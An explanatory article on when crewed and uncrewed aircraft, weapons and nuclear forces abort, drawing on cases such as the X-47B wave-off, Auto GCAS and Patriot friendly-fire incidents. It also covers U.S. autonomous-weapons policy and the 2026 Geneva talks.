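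The US Navy's X-47B, an experimental jet with no cockpit, is the best-known case of software breaking off a real approach. On July 10, 2013 it landed twice on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush, catching a cable on the deck with its hook. No uncrewed aircraft had done this before. The third attempt failed, and early reports differed on who had called it off. *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) reported that the aircraft "was told to abort". Breaking Defense (2013) gave a fuller sequence after Navy officials briefed reporters the next day:

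1. The aircraft was about four miles behind the ship and two minutes from landing, with its hook and wheels down.
2. One of its three navigation computers produced a result that disagreed with the other two.
3. The aircraft broke off the approach without a human command and flew past the ship.
4. It reported the problem, and its controllers sent it ashore.

Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013) agrees, quoting Mathias Winter, the admiral in charge, who described an "autonomous wave off", after which the aircraft waited for instructions. The flight testers chose an airfield at Wallops Island because it was closer than the aircraft's home base. The order described in the earlier report, which also relied on Winter, was to fly to Wallops. Most likely, software aborted the landing and people then chose the diversion.

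Two of the three computers still agreed, so the X-47B could probably have landed safely. But if one of those two had then failed, they might have disagreed, with no way to tell which was right. The only losses from going around were some fuel and a missed test, while a navigation error could have sent the jet into people and aircraft on the deck. Captain Jaime Engdahl, the programme manager, said that so close to them "you just have to be sure". A crewed jet should abort just as readily, because the people on deck are in the same danger.

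The software had already been tested at breaking off an approach. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* reports five planned tests of this during the programme, though the aircraft had never before diverted to another airfield. It also had an airfield within reach, about 70 miles away. In mid-ocean with little fuel, a false abort might lose the aircraft, so the software would need a higher threshold for aborting.

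### When the link fails

If an uncrewed aircraft loses its link, it follows a plan that its operators loaded earlier. Plans vary, but a full one has six steps:

| Step | Purpose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Lets a brief interruption end | The aircraft flies on towards a hazard |
| Climb | Clears hills and may restore a direct radio link | The engine is failing, or another aircraft is above |
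| Loiter | Gives operators time to fix the link | Fuel runs low, or the aircraft circles in busy airspace |
| Return | Brings the aircraft home by a known route | The route is out of date, or navigation has failed too |
| Divert | Uses another airfield if home is unsuitable | The airfield is closed, or nobody there expects it |
| Terminate | Ends the flight where few people are at risk | The aircraft cannot reach the place, or people are there |

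An uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link needs a threshold for how long to wait before aborting the flight. Suppose that 99 out of 100 interruptions end within 30 seconds. An aircraft that turned back at once would make 99 needless returns for each necessary one. Waiting 30 seconds avoids the needless returns, but an aircraft travelling at 200 metres per second flies 6 kilometres in that time, which is reasonable over open sea but too far near a busy airport.

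The lost-link plan is designed for cases where only the link has failed. In April 2006 the pilot of a US border-patrol Predator B had trouble with a control console and switched to another. A lever on the second console was in the position that cuts off fuel, so the engine stopped. Without knowing why the aircraft was losing altitude, the pilot switched off the link, expecting the plan to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet. It could not climb without an engine, and it crashed near Nogales, Arizona.

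The plan may also fail to start. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault stopped it from returning to base. It flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. A year earlier, a US Air Force fighter shot down a Reaper over Afghanistan after the Reaper's operators lost control of it and it headed for the border.

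Air traffic controllers cannot talk to an aircraft with no link and no pilot, so they need to know beforehand what it will do. Its transponder, the radio that identifies it on their screens, can send a code meaning "lost link", and they can then move other traffic out of the way. In war, the same predictability helps the enemy. If a CCA always went home when it lost its link, an enemy could drive it away by jamming the link. An air force may therefore want a CCA to keep flying if it loses the link over hostile territory, but to return or land if it loses it near a civil airport.

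### Ending the flight on purpose

If an aircraft on a test range heads for a town and cannot be turned back, someone has to bring it down, normally a range safety officer. The officer tracks the aircraft with independent equipment and works for the range, not for the test team, which has reasons to hope the problem will clear up. The officer's command usually sets off explosives on a rocket, but on an aircraft it may cut the engine and move the controls so that the aircraft spins down close by, or open a parachute.

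The termination system must work even if the aircraft fails, so American ranges generally require it to have separate receivers, batteries and wiring. They usually also require 99.9% reliability, shown with 95% confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row, because a system that was only 99.9% reliable would pass that many 5% of the time. Engineers therefore rely heavily on duplicated parts and tests of each component.

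A termination system this reliable could make up for a less reliable aircraft. In the earlier example of an aircraft that crashes once per 1,000 hours, the share of crashes over a city had to fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Stopping 99 out of 100 stray aircraft before they reached the city would be just enough, and stopping 999 in 1,000 would leave a tenfold margin. The line at which the officer must act also has to lie well inside the real boundary, because an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second travels 2 kilometres during ten seconds of hesitation.

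Accidental termination is the opposite danger. Ranges guard against it with covered switches, separate commands to arm and to terminate, and coded or encrypted signals. These precautions have to cover everyone who can transmit. In March 1999 a test range in Nevada sent a termination signal while checking its equipment. A Global Hawk flying over California received the signal, terminated its flight and crashed.

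Software can also issue the destruct command. Since 2017 SpaceX has launched Falcon 9 rockets with an onboard system that compares the rocket's position with limits loaded before launch and destroys the rocket if it crosses them. This removes the need for a command link and the delay while an officer reacts, but the system could destroy a healthy rocket if a limit or position reading is wrong. Even a correct command may not destroy a rocket immediately. When SpaceX's much larger Starship went out of control on its first full test flight in April 2023, its charges fired but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

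Termination can be an option even with people on board. The Space Shuttle carried astronauts, but its boosters had explosive charges because a stray Shuttle could have hit a city. In January 1986, a range safety officer used the charges to destroy Challenger's two boosters, which were still flying after the Shuttle had broken apart.

### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. In Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the company attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot was unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. The system entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It works in three stages:

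1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now, using its position, speed and performance.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain.
3. If waiting any longer would mean hitting the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

A rough formula gives the height this takes. For an aircraft diving at speed *v* and angle *γ*, which takes *t* seconds to level its wings and then pulls *n* g:

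*h* = *v* × sin *γ* × *t* + *v*² × (1 − cos *γ*) / ((*n* − 1) × *g*)

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height during a one-second roll and about 215 metres more during a 5 g pull-up. The system could wait until the aircraft was about 340 metres above flat ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and navigation. A pilot who took two seconds to react to a warning would need another 250 metres.

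Fighter pilots often dive close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command therefore has a rule that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". The designers ranked not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, and the pilot can override a recovery.

The simple formula for the abort threshold leaves out the option of waiting, so it seems to favor aborting a dive earlier, because a missed abort kills the pilot and a false one is only annoying. But waiting until the last moment adds no danger, and it shows whether the pilot is going to pull up. On a runway, every second of waiting uses up distance needed to stop. Designers should therefore make software decide early on the runway and late in a dive.

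Sources differ on how many pilots the system has saved. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, which have one pilot each, for a total of 16 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one, which would make the total 14. These figures are several years old, so the present total may be higher. The clearest cases are those in which the pilot was unconscious, such as the foreign trainee described in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

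NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel is about to fit the system to its F-16s. In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would soon add it to newer F/A-18s. Older F/A-18s, whose controls are less automated, are due to get a version that levels the wings and then gives the pilot instructions, according to the same Aviation Week report. This version should help disoriented pilots, but it cannot save a pilot who is unconscious and unable to follow the instructions.

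An uncrewed jet can use the same calculation. Because early pull-ups would not annoy a pilot on board, its designers could make it pull up sooner, with a larger margin for map errors, unless its task required flying very low.

### Landing when the pilot cannot

Emergency automatic landing software does more than Auto GCAS because it has to finish the flight. Autoland, made by the American company Garmin, is for small aircraft that often fly with one pilot. The FAA first approved it in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot seems incapacitated. It chooses a runway based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, announces its plans over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

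Its first complete use in a real emergency was on December 20, 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system switched itself on and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It sent controllers an automated voice message that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully able to fly, but they chose to leave the system on because the situation was complicated.

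So the software misjudged the pilots' condition and still made a sensible decision. A pilot who has lost cabin pressure may be confused without knowing it, and an unnecessary landing is much less serious than a crash. The pilots could also have switched the software off, which protected them from a bad false abort. An aircraft with nobody on board lacks that protection unless its link is working.

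The landing is good evidence that software can choose an airport and reach it when the engine and controls are working, but not that it could do the same in a damaged airliner. Airbus has tested automatic diversion and landing on an A350 in its DragonFly project, again with pilots on board.

### Which criteria should match

Crewed and uncrewed aircraft should use the same criteria for aborts that mainly protect people outside the aircraft. A jet approaching a crowded flight deck or about to cross an airliner's path should break off at the same level of doubt whether or not it has a pilot. If an abort would mainly protect the people on board, an aircraft with nobody on board can reasonably continue. For example, a Reaper drone with a rough-running engine over the sea may finish its task, while a crewed aircraft should turn back.

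After V1 the difference can run the other way, because stopping may hurt the people on board. Suppose a late stop is certain to wreck the aircraft and has a 20% chance of killing each person aboard. If continuing leads to a crash, it kills everyone aboard and ten people in a town below. Count the aircraft as 1 and each life as 10. A late stop costs the same whether or not it was necessary, so the threshold is the cost of stopping divided by the cost of a crash:

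| People aboard | Cost of stopping | Cost of a crash after continuing | Stop when the chance of a crash exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 121 | 4% |
| 100 | 201 | 1,101 | 18% |

If a fault gives a 2% chance of a crash after take-off, the empty aircraft should stop, even though that will wreck it, and the crewed ones should take off. The numbers are invented, and the result assumes that nobody is in the area beyond the runway. But the example shows that copying the crewed rule, "continue after V1", could put a town at risk to save an empty aircraft.

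The same reasoning applies to diversions. A crew with a failing engine should usually head for the nearest suitable runway, but an empty aircraft should take the route that endangers the fewest people, even if that makes it less likely to reach a runway. Its software needs an up-to-date map of where people are, and its owner must be willing to lose the aircraft rather than fly it over a town.

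## Calling off an attack

Calling off a strike mainly protects people outside the aircraft, so the same criteria should apply whether or not anyone is on board. Crewed and uncrewed aircraft differ in who or what watches the target, how quickly that person or software detects a problem, and whether a command to stop can still reach the weapon.

### From identification to impact

A planned strike passes through several stages, and someone can stop it at most of them:

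| Stage | Who or what can stop the strike | How |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | Intelligence analysts | Take it off the list |
| Approval | The commander, often with a lawyer's advice | Refuse, or ask for another look |
| Approach, up to release | The commander, the crew, a controller on the ground, or software | Hold fire or turn back |
| After release, while the weapon still accepts guidance | Whoever or whatever guides it | Steer it to empty ground or disarm it |
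| The last seconds | Nobody | It is too late |

Later checks can all miss a mistake made at the first stage. In the early days of the war with Iran, the United States hit a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A crew that trusts the target list will see a building where the list puts one and have little reason to call off the attack.

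Whether an attack can be called off after release depends on the weapon. A bomb that steers to fixed satellite coordinates normally can't receive new instructions. A laser-guided missile flies towards a spot of laser light that someone holds on the target, so moving the spot to empty ground diverts the missile. Recent versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile can receive a new target by satellite during flight. The AIM-120, which the YFQ-44A fired, gets updates from the launching aircraft for part of its flight and then homes in with its own radar, after which the shooter can no longer control it.

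Features that help a weapon survive jamming can also make it harder to stop. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. According to Just Security, operators chose the targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path and detonate by itself after losing its radio signal. An operator who noticed a mistake after the signal failed could not have stopped the drone. This would matter much more on a city street than it did at an airfield full of parked bombers, where little changes in a few seconds.

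### The duty to cancel

The main legal rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if "it becomes apparent" that any of these is true:

- The target is not a military objective.
- The target has special protection, as a hospital does.
- The expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

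An attacker therefore doesn't always have to stop when a civilian is present. If a strike on an ammunition depot would probably kill a passing cyclist, the commander has to weigh that death against the value of destroying the depot. The article also requires attackers to do everything feasible beforehand to verify that the target is military.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts the duty to cancel among the rules that bind every country in its 2005 study of customary law. Britain ratified the protocol with the understanding that the duty falls only on people who have the authority and the practical possibility of stopping the attack.

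That understanding is sensible for a gunner whose shell is already in the air, but if the duty applies only to those who can stop a weapon, an army might escape it by buying weapons that nobody can stop. The phrase "becomes apparent" has a similar weakness when software controls the weapon. If a missile's software looks only for tanks, it will never detect a school bus, so the bus never becomes apparent to anyone. The best reply is that the duty starts earlier. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, so a commander who knows that a weapon cannot detect a bus or be recalled should not fire it down a busy road.

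Suspending an attack can sacrifice much less than cancelling it, and this lowers the abort threshold, which is the chance that the target is civilian above which an aircraft should hold fire. Suppose that destroying a military target is worth 10 and that hitting civilians by mistake would do 90 units of harm. A fighter that must leave for lack of fuel loses the whole 10 by holding fire, so its threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. A drone that can circle for hours, and will get another chance nine times out of ten, loses only 1 on average, so its threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 90), or about 1%. These numbers are invented, and the law sets no percentage, although under it a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Still, an uncrewed aircraft's endurance can be a good reason to hold it to a stricter practice.

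### How late is too late

Suppose that a missile takes 30 seconds to reach a parked truck, and that a bus turns into the street after launch. Someone or something has to notice the bus, decide to abort and get a command to the missile, which then needs time to turn away:

Last useful moment = flight time − (recognition + decision + link delay + time to turn away)

All the times in this table are invented, and the bus travels at 15 metres per second.

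| | Pilot overhead | Remote crew | Software on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 8 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| Decision | 4 s | 4 s | 0 s |
| Link delay | 0 s | 2 s | 0 s |
| Turning away | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Total | 16 s | 15 s | 5 s |
| Last useful moment after launch | 14 s | 15 s | 25 s |
| Distance the bus covers in the time left | 240 m | 225 m | 75 m |

If the bus comes into view 20 seconds after launch, only the software can stop the attack in time, provided it can recognise a bus. The pilot does slightly worse than the remote crew because the example assumes that a pilot takes three seconds longer to spot the bus while flying the jet, which is longer than the link delay. The link delay can decide the outcome on a runway, but here the time taken to notice the bus matters more.

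The last row shows how far up the road a crew must look before firing. The remote crew needs to see that the street is clear for at least 225 metres, plus the radius of the explosion. A shorter flight leaves less time for a bus to appear but also less time to react. If the missile took only 10 seconds to arrive, the remote crew would have to see the bus 5 seconds before launch. The crew also needs an empty place to divert the missile to, which a dense city may not have.

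The person guiding a weapon may have only seconds to call off an attack. On April 12, 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American jet launched a bomb with a television camera in its nose at a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge just before impact. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the person guiding the bomb saw the train with less than a second to go. A critic argued that NATO had shown its video of the strike at several times the true speed. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that, even if the critic was right, the person had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

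The aircraft then attacked the bridge again. According to Clark, the crew aimed at the end away from the train, but the train had slid forward and smoke hid it. At least ten people died in the two strikes. The committee did not recommend an investigation, though its members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless. They were right to consider that attack separately, because the crew did not have to release the second bomb, while it was probably too late to call off the first strike by the time they could see the train.

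### Pilot, remote crew and software

A pilot on board can look around, and jamming cannot cut the pilot off from the aircraft. But a pilot who feels threatened may shoot too soon. In April 2002, an American F-16 pilot near Kandahar, Afghanistan, saw gunfire below, which came from Canadian soldiers on a night exercise. A controller told him to hold fire, but he replied that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb that killed four of the soldiers. Some of the ground controllers in Macdonald and Schneider's survey thought that sharing the danger makes a pilot more careful, but in this case it seems to have done the opposite. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to defend, so there is much less excuse for it to fire before someone has identified the target.

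A remote crew can watch a target for hours, in safety, with analysts and lawyers looking at the same video, but long observation can also strengthen a mistaken belief. On August 29, 2021, days after a bomb killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, US forces followed a white car around the city for about eight hours. They mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber and his errands for preparations for an attack. They then fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children.

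Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new evidence to what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, leaving ample time to stop. He thought the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one. He recommended assigning someone in the room to argue against the strike. A test range does something similar when it employs a safety officer who does not work for the test team.

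Software can react faster than either crew and does not get tired or frightened. However, it detects only the kinds of things its designers prepared it for, and a person raising both hands might be surrendering, stretching or waving to a friend.

Software could be allowed to stop an attack but never start one, which would use its speed without relying on its judgment. After a person approved a strike, the software would watch for children, buses or ambulances and steer the missile away if one appeared. If it failed to recognise a bus, the civilians would be no worse off than without the software, so long as the crew kept looking. There would be more false aborts, however, and an enemy could provoke them, for example by painting tanks to look like ambulances. Commanders could set a higher threshold for aborting where a false abort would leave their own troops under fire.

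### Automation bias and the Patriot

A person who has the final decision may still accept the computer's judgment without questioning it, because of the automation bias that Horowitz and colleagues warned about. The standard example involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system. Its computers classify what its radar detects and either advise the crew or, if the crew has set them to, fire automatically.

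On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The radio equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had very little time to decide, and their rules let them shoot in self-defence. They fired, killing both airmen.

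The British Ministry of Defence's investigation found faults well beyond that crew. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it had to cover many types used around the world. The crew had trained to recognise threats in general rather than those they were likely to meet in Iraq, and had not trained to spot false alarms. Their main communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture that other units had. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would have meant briefly suspending the attack, which would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

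On April 2 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, this time after the system wrongly reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. The people involved believed they still had to decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

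The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The board also noted that real missiles were rare in that campaign. Patriots engaged nine, while American and allied aircraft flew about 41,000 times.

With so many friendly aircraft flying, even very accurate software can produce a large share of false alarms. Suppose it had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, an error rate chosen for illustration. Over the actual number of flights, it would have raised nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew told that the software was "99.99% accurate" would be badly misled about how far to trust an alarm.

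A person's approval is most useful as a check when it rests on information from a separate source. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen came from the same computer as the warning. An F-22 pilot who approves a CCA's target may be in the same position if the only evidence is the track the CCA sends. The pilot's own radar, or a radar aircraft further back, would provide a better check. A rule to wait when there is time would also help.

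### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

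The directive does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under it, "a human operator has always been in the loop". It sets out how the department may approve autonomous weapons, which need no human approval for each target. Three senior officials must agree before formal development starts, and three must agree before anyone uses the weapon in operations. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

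Some weapons don't need this review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles by attacking equipment, not people;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles seems to fit the second description. The operator can intervene, but the battery may fire without approval. People exercise judgment partly through earlier choices, such as where to put the battery, when to switch it to automatic mode and what it should classify as a missile.

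Whether a CCA counts as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon can depend on the wording of its orders. If a pilot tells it to attack a particular flight of four enemy aircraft, it is semi-autonomous, even if its software decides when to fire at each one. If the order is to attack any aircraft of a certain type in an area, it is autonomous, because under the directive a general type does not count as a specific group. The department could approve that use, but only after a review. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack.

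The directive also covers aborts. A weapon that cannot stay within its intended limits must stop the attack or request instructions from its operator. For example, a loitering drone sent to hit a radar within 20 minutes should not select another target in minute 21. If the enemy is jamming the link, the drone cannot contact its operator and must stop, so the requirement works like a lost-link plan for attacks.

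This rule works well for limits that someone can state in advance. It helps less with a surprise inside those limits, such as a bus beside the right radar at the right time, unless the designers built the weapon to recognise that surprise. The operator still has a separate duty to follow the law of war, but can act on it only if the weapon sends back what its sensors detect. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones, although these are among the easiest to call off.

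The department's AI principles require more generally that engineers build AI systems so that people can "disengage or deactivate" any that behave in unintended ways. A CCA can meet this requirement by holding fire or flying home. A missile without a receiver cannot take commands after launch, so the requirement can only mean making a good decision before launching it.

### Who fired the CCA's missile

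In the live-fire test of July 2026, an operator ordered the YFQ-44A to engage, which is more human control than the directive requires. Officials promised that a human would continue to make that decision, but the U.S. Air Force's brief notice of the test used the weaker phrase "human oversight for weapon release", which could describe someone who could only stop the weapon.

The promise is an Air Force policy for this aircraft, so the service could relax it without changing the directive, provided that the CCA passed the senior review. The test also provided little evidence about aborts. The target existed only as data, so the operator could not mistake an airliner for it, and no bystander could enter the missile's path. A more informative trial would give operators several targets, including some wrong ones, and measure how many shots they stopped and how late they stopped them.

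### The order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise Directive 3000.09, partly to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, objecting that the deadline was too short to analyse the risks. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. An ally that was attacked might close its bases or airspace to American forces, so an enemy would have a motive to trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack.

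The loss of the Tornado shows that the first of these dangers is real. The second is more speculative, but an enemy could attempt it with little effort if the weapon is easy to deceive. Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory.

Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, since a commander gains nothing from one that hits the wrong target. He still thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law. The argument from self-interest is sound for friendly fire but weaker for civilians in another country, because the armed forces do not suffer most of the harm from those mistakes.

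In the same month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules as part of the 2027 defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists what the bill would require of autonomous weapons:

- human operators can supervise them;
- there is a way to intervene or terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- operators receive adequate monitoring data;
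- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The department would also have to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be the most useful part. On March 24, 2003, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt, but the incident was a second warning of the same problem, nine days before the Navy pilot died.

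The committee's rules would turn more of the directive's general principle into specific requirements, but like the directive, they would not require a person to approve every shot. A supervisor who can intervene but need not approve each shot is described as "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The rules also do not specify what should happen when jamming makes manual control impossible. The House committee's less specific version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave it more discretion. Liang also notes that the Senate bill would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to check the weapons, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

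The 90 days ran out on September 3. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Senate rules do not appear to have become law either. The same bill would also create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a November 30 memo in which officials still planned to discuss that command's powers with Congress and acknowledged that legislation might not pass. The command is meant to start work by October 2027, perhaps before anyone has settled the requirements for stopping its weapons.

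### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. More than 70 states have since supported using that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

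The experts adopted their report on September 4, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final text did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

The member states met in November to decide. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. But decisions need consensus, so any one country can block them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons.

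*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so this is one side's version. At about two in the morning on November 21, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

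The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome an achievement but accepts that people may focus on its shortcomings.

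The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the consensus rule, which would have let Russia or the United States block a finished treaty anyway. Supporters could negotiate somewhere else, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties and probably would not join this one.

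## How nuclear forces control launch, recall and abort

A mistaken air strike may kill dozens of people, but a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions and provoke retaliation that kills millions more. Nuclear forces therefore have far stronger safeguards against attacking by mistake than other forces do. Nearly all of these safeguards work before launch. A bomber crew can still turn back on the way to its target, but nobody can stop an operational nuclear missile after it has left its silo or submarine.

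### Always and never

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever its leader gives a valid order, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps meet one goal often makes the other harder to meet. A weapon that fails to launch on a valid order is like a false abort, and one that launches without a valid order is like a missed abort.

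Suppose a launch order has to pass three checks. Each lets a valid order through 99% of the time and an intruder through 1% of the time. Together, the three checks reduce the intruder's chance to one in a million, but valid orders succeed only 97% of the time. The one-in-a-million figure holds only if beating one check doesn't help with the next, which isn't true for an insider who knows all three.

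The US military measures the "always" half. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The instruction requires the services to estimate the chance that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out in time. The radio link that lets an aircraft launch land-based missiles is satisfactory if it works 99% of the time, and unacceptable below 96%.

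When planners calculate the chance that a weapon will reach its target, they leave out the share of valid orders that crews carry out. If crews carried out 95% of valid orders and 90% of launched weapons arrived, about 86% of the weapons ordered would arrive, but the planners' method would give 90%. Hayes worries that this overconfidence could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons.

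Nobody can measure the "never" half in the same way, because there has been no known unauthorised launch to count. That record is reassuring, but it cannot show that the risk is tiny. Even if the chance of an unauthorised launch had been 3.7% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 80 years without one.

### Locks, codes and a second person

Each of the main safeguards prevents a different mistake:

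| Safeguard | How it works | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | No one person can carry out a critical task alone | Launch or tampering by one person | Two people acting together |
| Permissive action link | A coded lock keeps the weapon from arming | Use by a thief or a rogue unit | Use by someone who has the code |
| Authenticated order | Crews check an incoming code against one in a safe | Obeying a forged or garbled order | Obeying a genuine order based on a false alarm |
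| "Inhibit" command | One launch centre blocks a launch by another | Launch by a rogue crew | Anything after the missile has left |

*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how an American launch order travels from the president to the crews. The president proves their identity by reading a response from a laminated card. The Pentagon's command centre then sends the order, with an unlock code, directly to the crews. The crews check the order against the codes in their safes. Land-based missiles can launch two to seven minutes later, while submarines need 15 to 20 minutes.

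Ten people, normally working in pairs at five launch centres, control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. A launch requires two "votes". Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* that the two-person rule does not apply to the president, who needs nobody's approval to order a launch. The codes prove that the order came from the president, but not that the president has understood the situation or is thinking clearly.

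In the 1960s the United States began fitting locks called permissive action links to weapons it kept overseas, where a thief or an ally's soldiers might have got hold of one. The Navy long resisted similar locks, because a submarine that had lost contact with Washington might be unable to retaliate. Until 1997, its submarine crews could technically launch without a code from outside. Technicians unlock missile warheads before fitting them to the missiles, so from then on the safeguard is the code that the crew needs to launch.

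Presidents used to protect the "always" half by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower let air-defence forces use them against attacking bombers, and he later let some commanders retaliate for a major attack if they couldn't reach the president. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country had attacked. Later presidents withdrew these permissions as communications improved, and the last formal one seems to have ended in 1992.

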